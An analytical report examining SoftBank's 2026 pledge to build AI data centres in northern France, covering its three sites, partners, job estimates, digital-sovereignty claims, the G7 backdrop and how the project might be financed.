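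A legal notice at the foot of the release also warns that SoftBank's announcements may contain forward-looking statements, that these are subject to risks and uncertainties, and that actual results may differ materially from them. The notice deserves little weight, because listed companies routinely add them and the release on Le Bosquel has the same one, word for word. Still, if SoftBank had built only half of the first phase by 2031, an investor would find it hard to argue that the company had guaranteed the rest.

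Macron and SoftBank may have been describing different things. Macron applied "sûr et ferme" to the gigawatts, just after discussing the sites and the work that RTE and local authorities had done to get them connected quickly. In English he said that the three sites were "already secured". He may have meant that France could supply the land and the electricity, over which his government had real influence. He could not vouch in the same way for SoftBank's future spending, and the "confirmed" €45 billion goes further than anything the company put in writing.

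He had used that word before, about the Fluidstack project that fell through. SoftBank's pledge was more specific, with three named sites and a French industrial partner, but on 1 June its rights to those sites were at different stages. At Le Bosquel, for example, the local authorities had selected SoftBank's joint venture to develop the campus, a step that comes before signing a contract to build it.

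## The three northern sites and the partners

By 1 June 2026 SoftBank had won competitions for Le Bosquel and Bouchain, two of its three sites in Hauts-de-France, but had not announced a lease for either. The third site, Loon-Plage in the port of Dunkirk, would supply more than half of the first phase. SoftBank had not published the site's capacity or how it had obtained the land.

France's most powerful data centre had a capacity of 250 MW in July 2025, according to EDF's *Énergies des territoires* (2025). Bouchain would have 1.6 times that capacity, Le Bosquel four times and Loon-Plage almost seven times.

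### The land at Le Bosquel

Le Bosquel is a village of 350 people, 20 kilometres from Amiens and less than 500 metres from the A16 motorway, according to Louis's *« L'IA s'installe chez les “bouseux” »* (November 2026), which is hostile to the project. The Communauté de communes Somme Sud-Ouest (CC2SO), a group of local municipalities, owns a business zone of about 47 hectares there.

Much of the zone's history comes from CC2SO's *Protocole d'accord transactionnel* (2025), a draft settlement of a lawsuit over the land. The news site Mediacités put the draft online. The place and date of signature are blank, so the two sides may have changed the terms or never signed. The draft's account of earlier events is safer to rely on, because CC2SO wrote it for its opponents to sign.

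In June 2022 CC2SO promised to sell the zone to L'Européenne, a company that wanted to build a logistics park. CC2SO declared in May 2024 that the promise had lapsed, and L'Européenne sued that August to keep it in force. In September the prefect of the Somme refused the park an environmental permit. CC2SO meanwhile called for proposals for a data centre on the same land, but it abandoned that call on 5 November 2025 and planned a new one.

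CC2SO was already planning a new call four months before the press reported Fluidstack's withdrawal. This complicates the usual explanation that CC2SO reopened the site because Fluidstack withdrew in March 2026. *Fluidstack*, an entry in Baxtel's online directory of data centres, gives that explanation. The draft does not mention Fluidstack, so it is unclear whether the company had already lost interest by November or was one of the bidders in the call that CC2SO cancelled.

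The lawsuit was a problem for any new developer, since a court might have ruled that L'Européenne still had a right to buy the land. Under the draft, L'Européenne would drop its claim. If the new call succeeded, CC2SO would pay L'Européenne and its main shareholder 10% of what the winning developer paid it on signing, up to a maximum of €15 million. CC2SO would have to receive €150 million, or about €3.2 million per hectare, to reach that maximum, so both sides must have thought a payment of that size possible. Neither CC2SO nor SoftBank has published what SoftBank offered.

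This time CC2SO wanted to grant a construction lease rather than sell the land. Under this type of French contract, a tenant rents land for decades and puts up its own buildings, which normally pass to the landowner when the lease ends. The tenant would pay a fixed sum for the value of the land, at signature or soon after, and then an annual amount that would give CC2SO a share in the site's operation.

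In May 2025 CC2SO also advertised for a contractor to carry out archaeological excavations on the zone, according to *Réalisation de fouilles archéologiques ZAC de le Bosquel* (2025), a notice in BOAMP, the official bulletin of public contracts.

### The joint venture with Sesterce

SoftBank owns the majority of the joint venture that CC2SO selected for the 1 GW campus, and Sesterce owns the rest, but the companies have not disclosed the exact shares. SoftBank probably entered the contest late, since CC2SO had not picked a developer in mid-March and Macron first approached Son around the start of April. Sesterce may already have been bidding, which would explain why SoftBank has a French co-owner at Le Bosquel and has named none at the other two sites. Neither company has described how they became partners.

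Youssef El Manssouri, the chief executive, and Anthony Tchakerian, the general manager, founded Sesterce in 2018. In the company profile attached to SoftBank Group's release, Sesterce says it develops and operates AI data centres in Europe and elsewhere for businesses, AI developers and hyperscalers. The profile does not name any completed data centre or give the capacity of those Sesterce operates.

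Sesterce's best-documented earlier project is an AI campus in the Drôme, in south-eastern France, where it wanted to bring companies and universities together for applied research. It also planned to build on former industrial or polluted land in two other regions, according to an ActuIA article by Nachez. These were only plans, and the partners cited no completed site of comparable size when they announced Le Bosquel. Sesterce may well be good at running AI chips for customers, but building a gigawatt campus takes different skills.

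The two companies described their division of labour only in general terms. SoftBank would contribute its "global AI infrastructure platform" and Sesterce its "data center capabilities". The joint venture also plans a €10 million endowment fund for the district, managed with the regional council, to promote the use of AI in local businesses, schools and associations. The fund would equal less than 0.1% of the cost of a 1 GW campus, which would be about €14.5 billion at the first phase's average cost per gigawatt. The architects, Patriarche, have included a community centre for residents in the campus plan.

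Mouchel-Blaisot, the prefect, said state officials had given CC2SO "rigorous and independent expertise" throughout the call. His office also decides on environmental permits. It had refused one for the logistics park on this land, and the campus would need its own permit.

Published figures for the site differ. Baxtel's *Bosquel Business Park (Hauts-de-France)* lists 33 hectares as immediately available to the developer. The whole zone covers 47 hectares, but Louis reports 64 hectares of farmland. The larger area may include land outside the zone, but SoftBank has not confirmed this. Baxtel and Louis both put the maximum power at 1.4 GW, while SoftBank gives 1 GW.

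SoftBank may be counting only the power for its computers, while the higher figure includes cooling and electrical losses. The extra 400 MW is more likely room for expansion, because cooling and losses rarely add as much as 40% in a modern data centre. Fluidstack had also told World Nuclear News that it planned to expand beyond its first gigawatt by 2028.

Baxtel also reports that 240 MW should be available within two years. If so, La Tribune Dimanche's opening date of 2028 looks less tight, because SoftBank could run one or two buildings on that power while RTE finished the rest of the connection.

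By 1 June, CC2SO had given the joint venture only the right to negotiate. Under the draft settlement, CC2SO and the developer first sign a promise of a lease, then the lease itself, and the developer then pays the fixed sum. Neither side had announced a promise of a lease when Son and Macron presented the project.

### EDF's five-week competition for Bouchain

The Bouchain site is outside Valenciennes, on the land of a former EDF power station in the communes of Bouchain and Mastaing. A 585 MW gas-fired plant still operates there, next to the closed 250 MW coal plant, according to Data Center Map's *SoftBank Bouchain*. SoftBank would build a 400 MW data centre, which would cost about €5.8 billion at the first phase's average cost per megawatt.

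The site of an old power station suits a data centre because the land is already industrial and served by high-voltage lines. At Montereau, south-east of Paris, EDF launched a call in March 2025 that led to exclusive negotiations with OpCore, a joint venture of the French telecoms group iliad and funds run by the investor InfraVia. EDF put OpCore's investment there at about €4 billion, for several hundred megawatts.

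EDF chose SoftBank for the Bouchain site within 36 days of opening the competition. According to EDF (2026), the competition opened on 24 April, applications were due by 11 May and initial proposals by 25 May. EDF had chosen SoftBank by 30 May, so it spent at most five days comparing proposals for a project worth billions. It had reserved the right to pick a winner from the initial proposals, without further rounds.

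The dates raise the suspicion that EDF designed the call for SoftBank. The call opened about three weeks after Macron's request to Son in Tokyo and closed a week before the Choose France summit. French officials were looking for land for Son at the time, and a company that had spent weeks discussing sites with them would have found a 17-day application period easier to meet than a newcomer would.

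But there is no direct evidence of favouritism. EDF had been running such calls for more than a year, and the summit was a natural deadline for anyone with a French data centre to announce. EDF said it would apply objective and non-discriminatory criteria, chiefly each project's technical, legal and financial solidity and its fit with the site and the environment. It has not said how many companies applied, but it called SoftBank "Preferred Bidder No. 1", which suggests that it ranked at least one other candidate. EDF could presumably turn to that candidate if the negotiations failed.

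A preferred bidder has the first chance to negotiate a contract but does not yet have one. EDF described three remaining steps:

1. SoftBank carries out due diligence, meaning the technical, environmental and administrative studies it needs before it can go ahead.
2. During that phase, EDF and SoftBank sign a preliminary construction lease.
3. They sign the final lease once SoftBank has the necessary permits.

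This order protects both companies, because SoftBank need not take on a long lease before it knows whether it may build, and EDF keeps its land if SoftBank cannot get the permits. SoftBank could also still pull out at Bouchain well after the summit. EDF did not give a date for either lease.

Lescure, the economy minister, described EDF as SoftBank's partner at Bouchain. EDF would be the landlord and could also sell SoftBank electricity, since it offered bidders tailored supply contracts. Neither company said EDF would invest in the data centre.

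### Loon-Plage and the port's other data centre

SoftBank gave no capacity for Loon-Plage. The first phase totals 3.1 GW, including 1 GW at Le Bosquel and 400 MW at Bouchain. That leaves 1.7 GW, or 55% of the phase, for Loon-Plage, assuming SoftBank measured all its sites in the same way.

SoftBank obtained fast-track status for a 1.3 GW project in France in November 2026, according to Eastmoney's *软银在法国获得1.3吉瓦数据中心项目的快速通道地位* (2026), a later one-line wire item that does not name the site. The 1.3 GW figure does not match either of the two capacities that SoftBank and EDF published, or the 1.7 GW remainder.

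How SoftBank would get the land is also unclear. In SoftBank's release, the head of the port, Maurice Georges, and the mayor of Dunkirk, Patrice Vergriete, welcomed the project as the result of close work between the port, Business France and local bodies. They added that it came "alongside an ongoing competitive tender process" for a data centre at the port's Western Harbour. This wording could mean that SoftBank was still competing for its own site.

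The tender almost certainly concerns a different site. Grand Port Maritime de Dunkerque's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt* (2026) offers 21 hectares south of the Western Harbour, in the communes of Saint-Georges-sur-l'Aa, Bourbourg and Craywick, and none of it is in Loon-Plage. The port asked for projects of 400 to 700 MW, and RTE would guarantee no more than 700 MW, well under half of what SoftBank needs. First offers were due on 15 May and at least one round of negotiation was to follow, which explains why Georges and Vergriete called the process "ongoing" two weeks later.

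Georges and Vergriete spoke of this tender as separate from SoftBank's project. The port has not named the bidders, so SoftBank might also have bid. The figures could fit, because 1.7 GW is 700 MW plus 1 GW, but SoftBank would then have been counting capacity from a competition it had not yet won.

The port's tender document also shows that the state gave fast-track status to the land south of the Western Harbour in December 2025. Dunkirk's 700 MW fast-track allowance therefore probably belongs to whoever wins the tender, so SoftBank may not have it for Loon-Plage.

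At least one plot is plausible for SoftBank's project. The state's regional development agency, ANCT, lists 55 hectares of port land at Loon-Plage for industry or logistics, with "significant power available after 2028". At the power per hectare that the port expects from the winner of its tender, 1.7 GW would need about 51 hectares; at Le Bosquel's density, it would need about 80. The plot could therefore be large enough, but neither SoftBank nor the port has said that it is the site.

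The port's involvement suggests that it would be SoftBank's landlord. If so, it might want terms similar to those in the tender. Under the tender, the port would reserve the land for the winner for two years, extendable to three, while the winner completed studies and obtained permits. It would then grant a construction lease of 40 years or more, with a fixed rent and a further charge for every megawatt-hour of electricity the tenant used.

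The minimum fee for reserving the land is €5 per square metre a year, or about €1 million a year for the 21 hectares. A winner that defaulted through its own serious fault would owe a €2 million penalty. Both sums are small next to the roughly €10 billion that a 700 MW data centre would cost at the average rate of SoftBank's first phase, so they would do little to stop a developer from withdrawing. The grid connection would be a stronger commitment, because RTE wants 30% of the connection cost paid within three months of the promise of a lease.

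No one has mentioned a competition for the Loon-Plage land. The port held one for the land south of the Western Harbour, even though it classes that land as its private property, to which the rules on awarding public land do not automatically apply. The port may have had good legal grounds to deal with SoftBank directly at Loon-Plage, or it may have run a procedure that it did not publicise. Loon-Plage is the largest of the three sites, but there was less public information about it than about the other two, although Macron described all three as secured.

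### The two factories at Dunkirk

SoftBank's enclosure factory and Schneider Electric's power-module factory at the port of Dunkirk would supply SoftBank's French data centres. The factories were the firmest part of the plan on 1 June because the two companies had signed their partnership agreement, but they were also one of the smallest parts.

SoftBank did not say whether "enclosures" meant the cabinets that hold servers or the larger shells that house whole modules of equipment. If it meant cabinets, the first phase alone would need about 31,000 of them at 100 kilowatts each, which would take a factory several years to make.

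A power module contains the equipment that a data centre needs between the grid and its computers, such as transformers, switches and backup batteries. Electricians normally install this equipment piece by piece once the building is up, then wire and test it. With prefabrication, factory workers do most of this in advance, mounting the equipment on a frame, connecting it and testing it while builders are still laying the data centre's foundations. Crews on site then only have to set down the finished modules and join them together.

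Most of the time saved comes from doing the two jobs at once. Repetition also saves time, because people who assemble the same module hundreds of times make fewer mistakes than crews who wire each building from scratch. The method also requires fewer electricians on site, which matters if SoftBank builds three very large campuses in one region at the same time. Blum, the chief executive of Schneider Electric, which sells prefabricated modules, called them "a key lever" for building quickly and on a large scale.

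Prefabrication does not shorten permitting or the wait for a grid connection, which may well take longer than construction. The companies also have to build the factories first, and SoftBank's release included no opening date for either factory. For the first part of Le Bosquel to open in 2028, its power modules would have to be ready in 2027 or early 2028. Schneider Electric already makes such modules, so it could presumably supply the first buildings from existing plants and later ones from Dunkirk.

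Schneider Electric is a supplier to the data centres themselves. SoftBank said it would use the company's energy technology, but did not say that Schneider Electric would own a share of any campus.

### SB Energy and the robots

SoftBank named SB Energy, an American company it owns with outside investors, as a development partner for all of its French projects. SB Energy grew out of a Japanese renewable-energy business of the same name, which SoftBank has since sold to the trading company Toyota Tsusho. The investment firm Ares invested up to $600 million in the American company in 2022, and OpenAI invested $500 million in 2026, according to Blackman.

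SB Energy has more relevant experience than Sesterce has shown. It is leading construction of a 1.2 GW Stargate site for OpenAI in Milam County, Texas, and is also involved in SoftBank's Ohio project. SoftBank did not say what SB Energy would do in France, but it seems most likely to manage design and construction, as in Texas. It would have less reason to build power plants in a country that Son chose for its surplus electricity.

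Some of its American experience may not transfer easily. The Ohio project has 3,700 acres (about 1,500 hectares) for 10 GW of data centres and power generation. The Le Bosquel site, which is beside a village, would fit a tenth of that capacity into about a thirtieth of the area, partly because it would not have its own power stations.

The robots planned for Dunkirk would help make data-centre equipment. SoftBank said in its release that the cluster would combine its own robotics and automation skills with Schneider Electric's industrial expertise, and Lescure called the result a "robotized plant". On 1 June, Son and Macron had discussed manufacturing AI robots in France, which would be a different and much more ambitious business, but neither man named a site, a sum or a date for it. In its written plan, SoftBank says it hopes Dunkirk will become a centre for robotics, but the plan does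 not include a factory that builds robots.

The table gives the position on 1 June 2026.

| Site | Capacity | Landowner | Partner | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le Bosquel (Somme) | 1 GW | CC2SO | Sesterce, minority owner of the joint venture | Selected by CC2SO; no lease announced |
| Bouchain (Nord) | 400 MW | EDF | EDF, as landlord | Preferred bidder; preliminary and final leases still to sign |
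| Loon-Plage, Dunkirk (Nord) | about 1.7 GW, by subtraction | not stated, probably the port | no site-specific partner named | Announced; no selection procedure or contract published |
| Two factories, port of Dunkirk | not applicable | not stated | Schneider Electric | Partnership agreement signed; no opening dates |

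## The G7 and the dispute over jobs and digital sovereignty

France hosted the G7, the yearly summit of seven large industrial democracies, at Évian on 15–17 June 2026. Son and Macron had presented the SoftBank plan in Paris two weeks earlier. SoftBank made the pledge as a company, and the other G7 governments were not parties to it.

### A backdrop at Évian

Macron had political reasons to put AI high on the agenda. He cannot run again in 2027, and his wider effort to bring industry back to France had largely failed, according to Energy Connects. The summit was one of his last chances to present himself abroad as the president who put Europe back in the technology race, and the data-centre pledges were useful evidence for that claim. However, Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* that the pitch relied on money Macron did not control.

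The plan seems to have played little part in the summit. In his closing statement, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (2026), Macron listed nine declarations that the leaders had adopted unanimously, on subjects including cancer, critical minerals and drug trafficking. None was about investment in data centres. He said in passing that all the leaders wanted "computing capabilities and data centres", but did not mention SoftBank.

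On the last day, the leaders had lunch with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several smaller AI developers. They discussed access to the most advanced models and the security threats AI could pose, according to the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto. The guest lists in ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) and a Reuters report carried by Mix 92.9 do not include Son or anyone else from SoftBank. Reuters called its list non-exhaustive, so a SoftBank executive may have attended, but reporters would probably have named Son if he had been there. The Japanese company on both lists was Sakana AI, which develops AI models.

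Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, the backer of a rival French project, did attend. Macron had negotiated MGX's pledge with him. In *The Company They Keep*, Behram (2026) singled out his attendance, along with that of other guests, as a sign of the G7's changing priorities. His presence had more to do with oil and the conflict in the Gulf than with the Fouju campus.

### Building work and permanent jobs

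SoftBank said on 30 May that its investment would create "thousands of high-skilled jobs" in fields from engineering to maintenance and manufacturing. It did not say exactly how many, or how long the jobs would last. Business France puts the first phase at about 8,600 jobs in construction, 900 in running the data centres and 350 in the factories at Dunkirk.

"Thousands" is therefore accurate, but 87% of those 9,850 jobs are in construction and would end when the building work finished. The other 1,250 could last, though the 350 factory jobs look less secure than the 900 at the data centres because the factories would need other customers once SoftBank had equipped its French sites. SoftBank gave no job figures for the extension. At the first phase's staffing rate, running another 1.9 GW would take about 550 people.

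SoftBank's figure of 8,600 construction jobs could be the number of people on site at the busiest time, or the total who work on the project over several years, in which case far fewer would be there in any one month. It amounts to about 190 jobs per billion euros. The MGX consortium expects up to 500 construction jobs at its second site, or 67 per billion. At Escaudain, where Data4 (2026) plans to spend €5 billion, Business France expects up to 1,000, or 200 per billion. SoftBank's estimate is therefore not unusually high, but the companies can hardly all be counting the same way.

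Capacity is a better basis than investment for comparing operating jobs, because some investment figures include chips. The table uses the figures the companies gave for the summit.

| Project | Capacity | Operating jobs | Jobs per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank, first phase | 3.1 GW | 900 | 290 |
| of which Le Bosquel | 1 GW | 400 | 400 |
| Nebius, Béthune | 240 MW | about 120 | 500 |
| Verne and Ardian, Paris region | 500 MW | about 330 | 660 |

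SoftBank promises the fewest jobs per gigawatt, which makes its estimate more believable. Very large campuses should need fewer people per megawatt, because one control room or security post can cover more equipment.

The 400 jobs at Le Bosquel are hard to reconcile with the total of 900, because they would leave only 500 for Dunkirk and Bouchain, which together have more than twice Le Bosquel's capacity. If all three sites had as many jobs relative to capacity as Le Bosquel, the total would be 1,240. The 400 and 900 figures may count different people. In the French edition of the press kit, Choose France specifies that the 900 jobs are "direct". SoftBank Group describes the 400 as "long-term skilled roles" and includes security and maintenance, which data-centre operators often give to contractors.

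Data4 promises 2,400 "permanent" jobs at Escaudain, six times as many as SoftBank promises at Le Bosquel. But Business France calls the same jobs "indirect", meaning that they would mostly be at suppliers and other businesses. SoftBank has not published an estimate of indirect jobs, so its promise is not comparable with Data4's.

Critics argue that data centres create few jobs compared with traditional industry, Energy Connects reports. Figures from the research firm Trendeo, cited in *Data centers* (Montor, 2026), support them. Trendeo counted €67 billion of French data-centre investment in 2025 for only 2,800 jobs, or about €24 million per job. SoftBank's first phase would cost €36 million for each operating or factory job. At the same summit, Amazon promised more than 3,000 permanent jobs for €400 million, according to Reuters' *Factbox-Major investment pledges at Choose France summit*.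 That is about €130,000 per job.

French taxpayers would not be paying the €36 million per job, so the high cost is mainly the investor's concern and the comparison with Amazon is less damning than it looks. But France would provide land and a very large share of its fast grid connections, and it is fair to ask how many jobs it could get by giving those to someone else. SoftBank's plan is still weak by that measure, because Nebius promises 70% more operating jobs per gigawatt and many factories employ hundreds of people on a small fraction of Le Bosquel's power.

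The industry is much more optimistic. Montor reports that it promises 50,000 direct jobs by 2030, but that researchers consider the effect on employment overstated. At SoftBank's ratio of jobs to capacity, 50,000 people could run about 170 GW of data centres, six times all the capacity that companies were seeking in France in January 2026. The forecast must therefore include many jobs besides running AI campuses, such as those in construction, equipment manufacturing or ordinary data centres.

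The jobs would matter more locally than nationally. The Le Bosquel campus would employ more people than live in the village, and most of the workers would have to commute from Amiens or elsewhere. SoftBank also plans to work with local universities, engineering schools and training institutions on the skills the sites need, but it has not named any or said how many people they would train.

### The endowment fund and local taxes

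The €10 million endowment fund at Le Bosquel is the only local payment with a published amount. Alain Desfosses, the president of CC2SO, which owns the land, presented it as part of his condition that the project benefit residents, businesses and public bodies. The joint venture has not said whether the fund would spend its capital or only the income, which would be €400,000 a year at a 4% return.

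Because the fund is meant to promote AI use, a school could presumably spend the money on AI training but not on a new roof. The joint venture would also benefit a little, since it sells the computing that AI users need.

The lease could bring in far more than the fund. CC2SO's draft settlement allowed for a payment of €150 million or more, which CC2SO could spend as it chose.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the tax revenue, for Le Bosquel or for the whole plan, so residents cannot tell whether taxes would be a major or minor benefit of the project. SoftBank would owe local property taxes, but the investment figure is a poor guide to the amount because those taxes fall mainly on land and buildings, whereas much of a data centre's cost is electrical equipment, cooling and chips. Corporation tax would go to the state and would depend on profits that the sites are unlikely to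 make in their first years. Business France also encourages companies to invest in the country by advertising a €10 billion cut in production taxes, which French companies pay whether or not they make a profit.

### Computers on French soil

Lescure, whose ministry is responsible for digital sovereignty, said the investment "contributes to our goal of digital sovereignty". SoftBank claimed the investment would support Europe's technological sovereignty, and Sesterce's founders called Le Bosquel part of "sovereign AI infrastructure". None of them defined the term. It can mean that the computers are in France, that French law governs the data on them, or that French or European organisations control the data centres' owner and customers.

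The government's case is mostly about location. On 1 June Macron said that France was making up Europe's lag in computing by turning existing electricity into AI capacity. He expected the plan to make France "by far" the leading European country for data centres. Son made a similar argument about speed. Rose and Bridge reported him as saying that the United States and China were moving fast, and that Europe, Japan and the rest of Asia had to do the same "not to be left out".

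If SoftBank builds the sites, Europe will have much more computing capacity, as Macron says. But even the full 5 GW would be only about a tenth of the AI capacity that Groupe d'études géopolitiques expected the United States to have in 2028. Macron also said that the capacity would be "pour le monde entier" (for the whole world), and nobody has promised to reserve any of it for Europeans.

Having the computers in France has some value. French authorities can inspect the buildings, enforce safety and environmental rules, and tax them. Nearby users get faster responses than they would from data centres in Texas. If a foreign government restricted exports of new AI chips, the chips already installed in Dunkirk would remain there.

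### Whose law, and whose control

French and EU law, including the EU's privacy rules, would apply to data held at the three sites. American law could also apply if the customer were an American cloud company. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can require such companies to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad.

France has a stricter standard for this problem. Its cybersecurity agency awards a label called SecNumCloud to cloud services that meet security requirements and are protected from non-European laws, partly through limits on foreign ownership. The German software company SAP said at the same Choose France summit that it would seek the label for a "sovereign" cloud at three data-centre sites near Paris. SoftBank's entry in the press kit does not mention the label. As a landlord, SoftBank might not need it, but cloud companies renting its space would need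 it to promise their users the same protection.

The plan is weakest on digital sovereignty. SoftBank is Japanese, and its development partner, SB Energy, is American. SoftBank expects to serve AI companies, cloud providers, businesses, public institutions and researchers, but has not said how many would be European. Hyperscalers are likely customers because few others can rent hundreds of megawatts. Energy Connects expects data centres in France to rely on American chips and cloud services.

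In *Data centers en France*, published on the French environmental news site Bon Pote, Kloetzli (2026) calls the sovereignty argument for such projects an "enfumage", or smokescreen. She cites a European Commission report predicting that Amazon, Microsoft and Google will run 65% of Europe's data centres by 2028. If SoftBank rented its sites to those three, France would supply the land and electricity, while foreign companies would decide who could use the computers and on what terms.

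Just before the G7, the US government barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended them for everyone to comply. Zach Meyers of the Brussels think tank CERRE told the Associated Press that countries cut off in this way could be "in an extremely vulnerable position". At Évian, Macron called the American decision "strictly nationalist", according to an AP report carried by WGAU Radio. More data centres in France would not have kept the models available, because the order applied to the company that made them.

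The best reply is that Europe cannot develop its own alternatives without computers to train and run them. Mistral, for example, could rent space from SoftBank instead of raising the money for a gigawatt campus. Macron's argument about the computing gap implies this, although he did not say that any French company would be a customer. A Japanese owner also fits his strategy of reducing dependence on the United States and China by working with other countries. TechRadar's *SoftBank offers €75 billion to help build Europe’s biggest data centre project* goes further and presents the investment as part of the EU's effort to rely less on American technology companies. That would be true only if enough customers were not American.

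French companies accept foreign money in projects they consider sovereign. In July the telecoms group Orange announced a €3 billion data-centre venture with Morrison, a New Zealand infrastructure investor, and both companies called it sovereign (Stan, 2026, *Orange and Morrison plan EUR 3bn French data centre venture*). But Orange would jointly control the venture, contribute five of its own data centres and use the capacity to serve its customers. SoftBank has offered no French company a comparable role. Sesterce owns a minority stake in one site, and Schneider Electric is a supplier.

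French politicians disagree about how much this matters. The far-right National Rally has supported faster permits for data centres, according to Energy Connects, although the economist Sylvain Bersinger warns that the party switches between welcoming technology and protectionism. On the left, Jean-Luc Mélenchon has called for the "decolonization of technology" from American influence, which would be hard to reconcile with renting the sites to hyperscalers. Neither was responding specifically to SoftBank's plan. Ruffin complains that the state asks data-centre developers for nothing in return. As a possible compromise, France could have made its fast grid connections conditional on SoftBank reserving some capacity for European users. Neither SoftBank's release nor its entry in the press kit mentions such a condition.

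## Who would pay: customers, lenders and SoftBank's own capital

On 1 June, Son said that SoftBank "does not put all of the money" into a project of this size. In the machine transcript *President Macron and SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son Deliver Joint Statement in Paris*, he said SoftBank would raise outside money through project finance, which it could do "because we have hyperscalers as our customers". He said SoftBank was already doing this in the United States, but did not name a customer for France.

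If Son meant this literally, lenders would provide most of the €45 billion for the first phase and would decide mainly based on who was going to rent the buildings. SoftBank's own finances would still matter, because someone has to pay for studies, deposits and early equipment orders before a bank will lend anything.

### From a lease to a loan

In project finance, a company that exists for one project borrows money and repays it mainly from that project's income. For a data centre, SoftBank and any partners would first set up this company to hold the land lease, the permits and the grid connection. The company would then look for a tenant with good credit, which bankers call an off-taker. The tenant would sign a lease of ten years or more and promise to pay rent even for space it left empty.

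Once it had that lease, the project company could borrow most of the construction cost. Banks would pay out the loan in stages as the buildings went up and take the buildings and the lease as security. The owners would put in the rest as equity. Once the tenant moved in, its rent would cover running costs first, then interest and repayments, and the owners would keep whatever was left.

Such loans are usually "non-recourse", which means that if the rent stops, the lenders can take over the project but cannot claim the owner's other assets. SoftBank's chief financial officer, Yoshimitsu Goto, said on 6 August that this kind of financing depends on the off-taker's credit, according to the transcript *Q1 2026 Softbank Corp Earnings Call*. He was talking about an American business, but the principle would be the same in France. Such financing suits SoftBank because a company like Microsoft has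 a much better credit rating than SoftBank, and a lease from Microsoft would let the project company borrow more cheaply. But lenders often want the owner to guarantee that it will finish the building, so SoftBank would probably carry more of the risk during construction than afterwards.

SoftBank has not disclosed how much equity it plans to use, so the table shows the first phase with two hypothetical equity shares. It also assumes 6% interest, equal yearly payments over 15 years, and lenders who want the rent, after running costs, to be 1.3 times the loan payments. None of these assumptions comes from SoftBank.

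| | Hypothetical 20% equity | Hypothetical 30% equity |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | €9 billion | €13.5 billion |
| Loans | €36 billion | €31.5 billion |
| Loan payments per year | €3.7 billion | €3.2 billion |
| Rent needed per year, after running costs | €4.8 billion | €4.2 billion |

Spread over five years of construction, the equity would come to €1.8 billion or €2.7 billion a year. SoftBank would pay less if it found co-investors.

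OpenAI signed a ten-year lease in Ohio. If a French tenant did the same, and the lenders wanted all their money back within the lease, the rent would have to be about a third higher than in the table. The owners could instead refinance part of the loan after ten years, but they would then be relying on getting a new lease.

Cost overruns would also fall on the owners first. Suppose the first phase cost 10% more than planned and the lenders refused to increase their loans. Owners who had budgeted for 20% equity would have to put in another €4.5 billion, raising their contribution by half.

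### Who would buy the chips

On 1 June, Son treated chips as an extra cost and did not say who would pay for them. At the chip cost per gigawatt of SoftBank's Ohio project, the first set of chips for 3.1 GW would cost nearly €90 billion, about twice as much as the first phase.

A hyperscaler would normally buy its own computing equipment. SoftBank would then be only a landlord, and its tenants would spend much more on the French sites than SoftBank and its lenders would. Very few companies could spend that much, which limits SoftBank's possible tenants for campuses of this size.

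SoftBank could also buy the chips and rent out computing, as it plans to do in the United States. SoftBank and its telecoms subsidiary said they would set up an American company, SB Neo, in July 2026, according to *SoftBank targets AI cloud market with 10GW US rental plan* (Chiang, 2026). SB Neo would start operating in the year from April 2027 and compete with neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius. Goto said SB Energy would supply the data centres to a special-purpose company, which would sell computing to customers as a cloud service.

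SoftBank has presented SB Neo as an American business. If it ran the same kind of business in France, again with 20% equity, the owners would have to invest nearly €27 billion in the first phase instead of €9 billion. Lenders would also want loans for chips repaid sooner than loans for buildings, because chips lose value much faster. Son expects to replace the chips in Ohio every five years.

### No named tenant

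As of early December 2026, SoftBank does not appear to have named a customer or a lender for any of the French sites. In its May announcement, it listed only the kinds of customer it expected and said it would work with SB Energy and unnamed "other strategic partners".

SoftBank has named only one co-investor, Sesterce, which is the minority owner of the Le Bosquel joint venture. Even a modest stake could be expensive for a company of Sesterce's size. If it owned a quarter of the venture, and the owners funded 20% of the cost of a €14.5 billion campus, Sesterce would owe about €725 million. SoftBank may have given Sesterce a stake in return for its work on the bid, or may plan to lend it the money, but neither company has explained the arrangement.

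There is no sign of a state loan, guarantee or subsidy for SoftBank. Bpifrance, the state investment bank, is a member of the rival MGX consortium but has no known role in SoftBank's plan. The fast-track status that SoftBank obtained in November could save it time, but Eastmoney did not mention any funding attached to it.

SoftBank may be negotiating leases in private. The French plan has gone six months without a tenant, only about a month longer than it took OpenAI to agree to lease the Ohio site after SoftBank announced that project. A tenant also has little reason to commit while SoftBank is still negotiating for land. But until a tenant commits, SoftBank cannot raise money the way Son described.

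Son's remark about hyperscalers is also hard to reconcile with SoftBank's American sites, because the tenant in both Texas and Ohio is OpenAI, which is not a hyperscaler. Axios reported that the Ohio deal came with a guarantee from Nvidia, which suggests that SoftBank or its lenders wanted more than OpenAI's own promise to pay. If OpenAI got into financial difficulty, SoftBank could lose rent and much of the value of its OpenAI shares at once. SoftBank has good reason to want hyperscalers as tenants in France, because they would reduce that risk.

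SoftBank has already had to offer tenants warrants, which give the holder the right to buy shares on set terms. In its August investor briefing, *Q1 FY2026 Earnings Results* (2026), SoftBank Group disclosed that its subsidiary Energy Global, which seems to be the parent of SB Energy, had granted warrants "as incentives" under data-centre leases. They were a liability of ¥1.05 trillion, or about $6.5 billion, at the end of June. The briefing did not name the holders. If a French tenant asked for something similar, the owners' return would be lower than the rent alone suggests.

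### What SoftBank could afford

SoftBank judges its financial safety mainly by its loan-to-value ratio, its net debt divided by the value of its holdings. Its policy is to keep this ratio below 25% in normal times and never to exceed 35%. It also aims to hold enough cash to repay the bonds maturing over the next two years. The September figures below come from 日本時事新聞's *ソフトバンクG、4〜9月期は純損失7680億円 米国の発電設備の見直しで5972億円の損失* (2026), a Japanese report on the results of 10 November.

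| 2026 | End of March | End of June | End of September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdings minus net debt | ¥40.1 trillion | ¥72.3 trillion | ¥59.8 trillion |
| Loan-to-value ratio | 17.0% | 13.0% | 15.9% |
| Cash position | ¥3.5 trillion | ¥2.3 trillion | ¥5.0 trillion |

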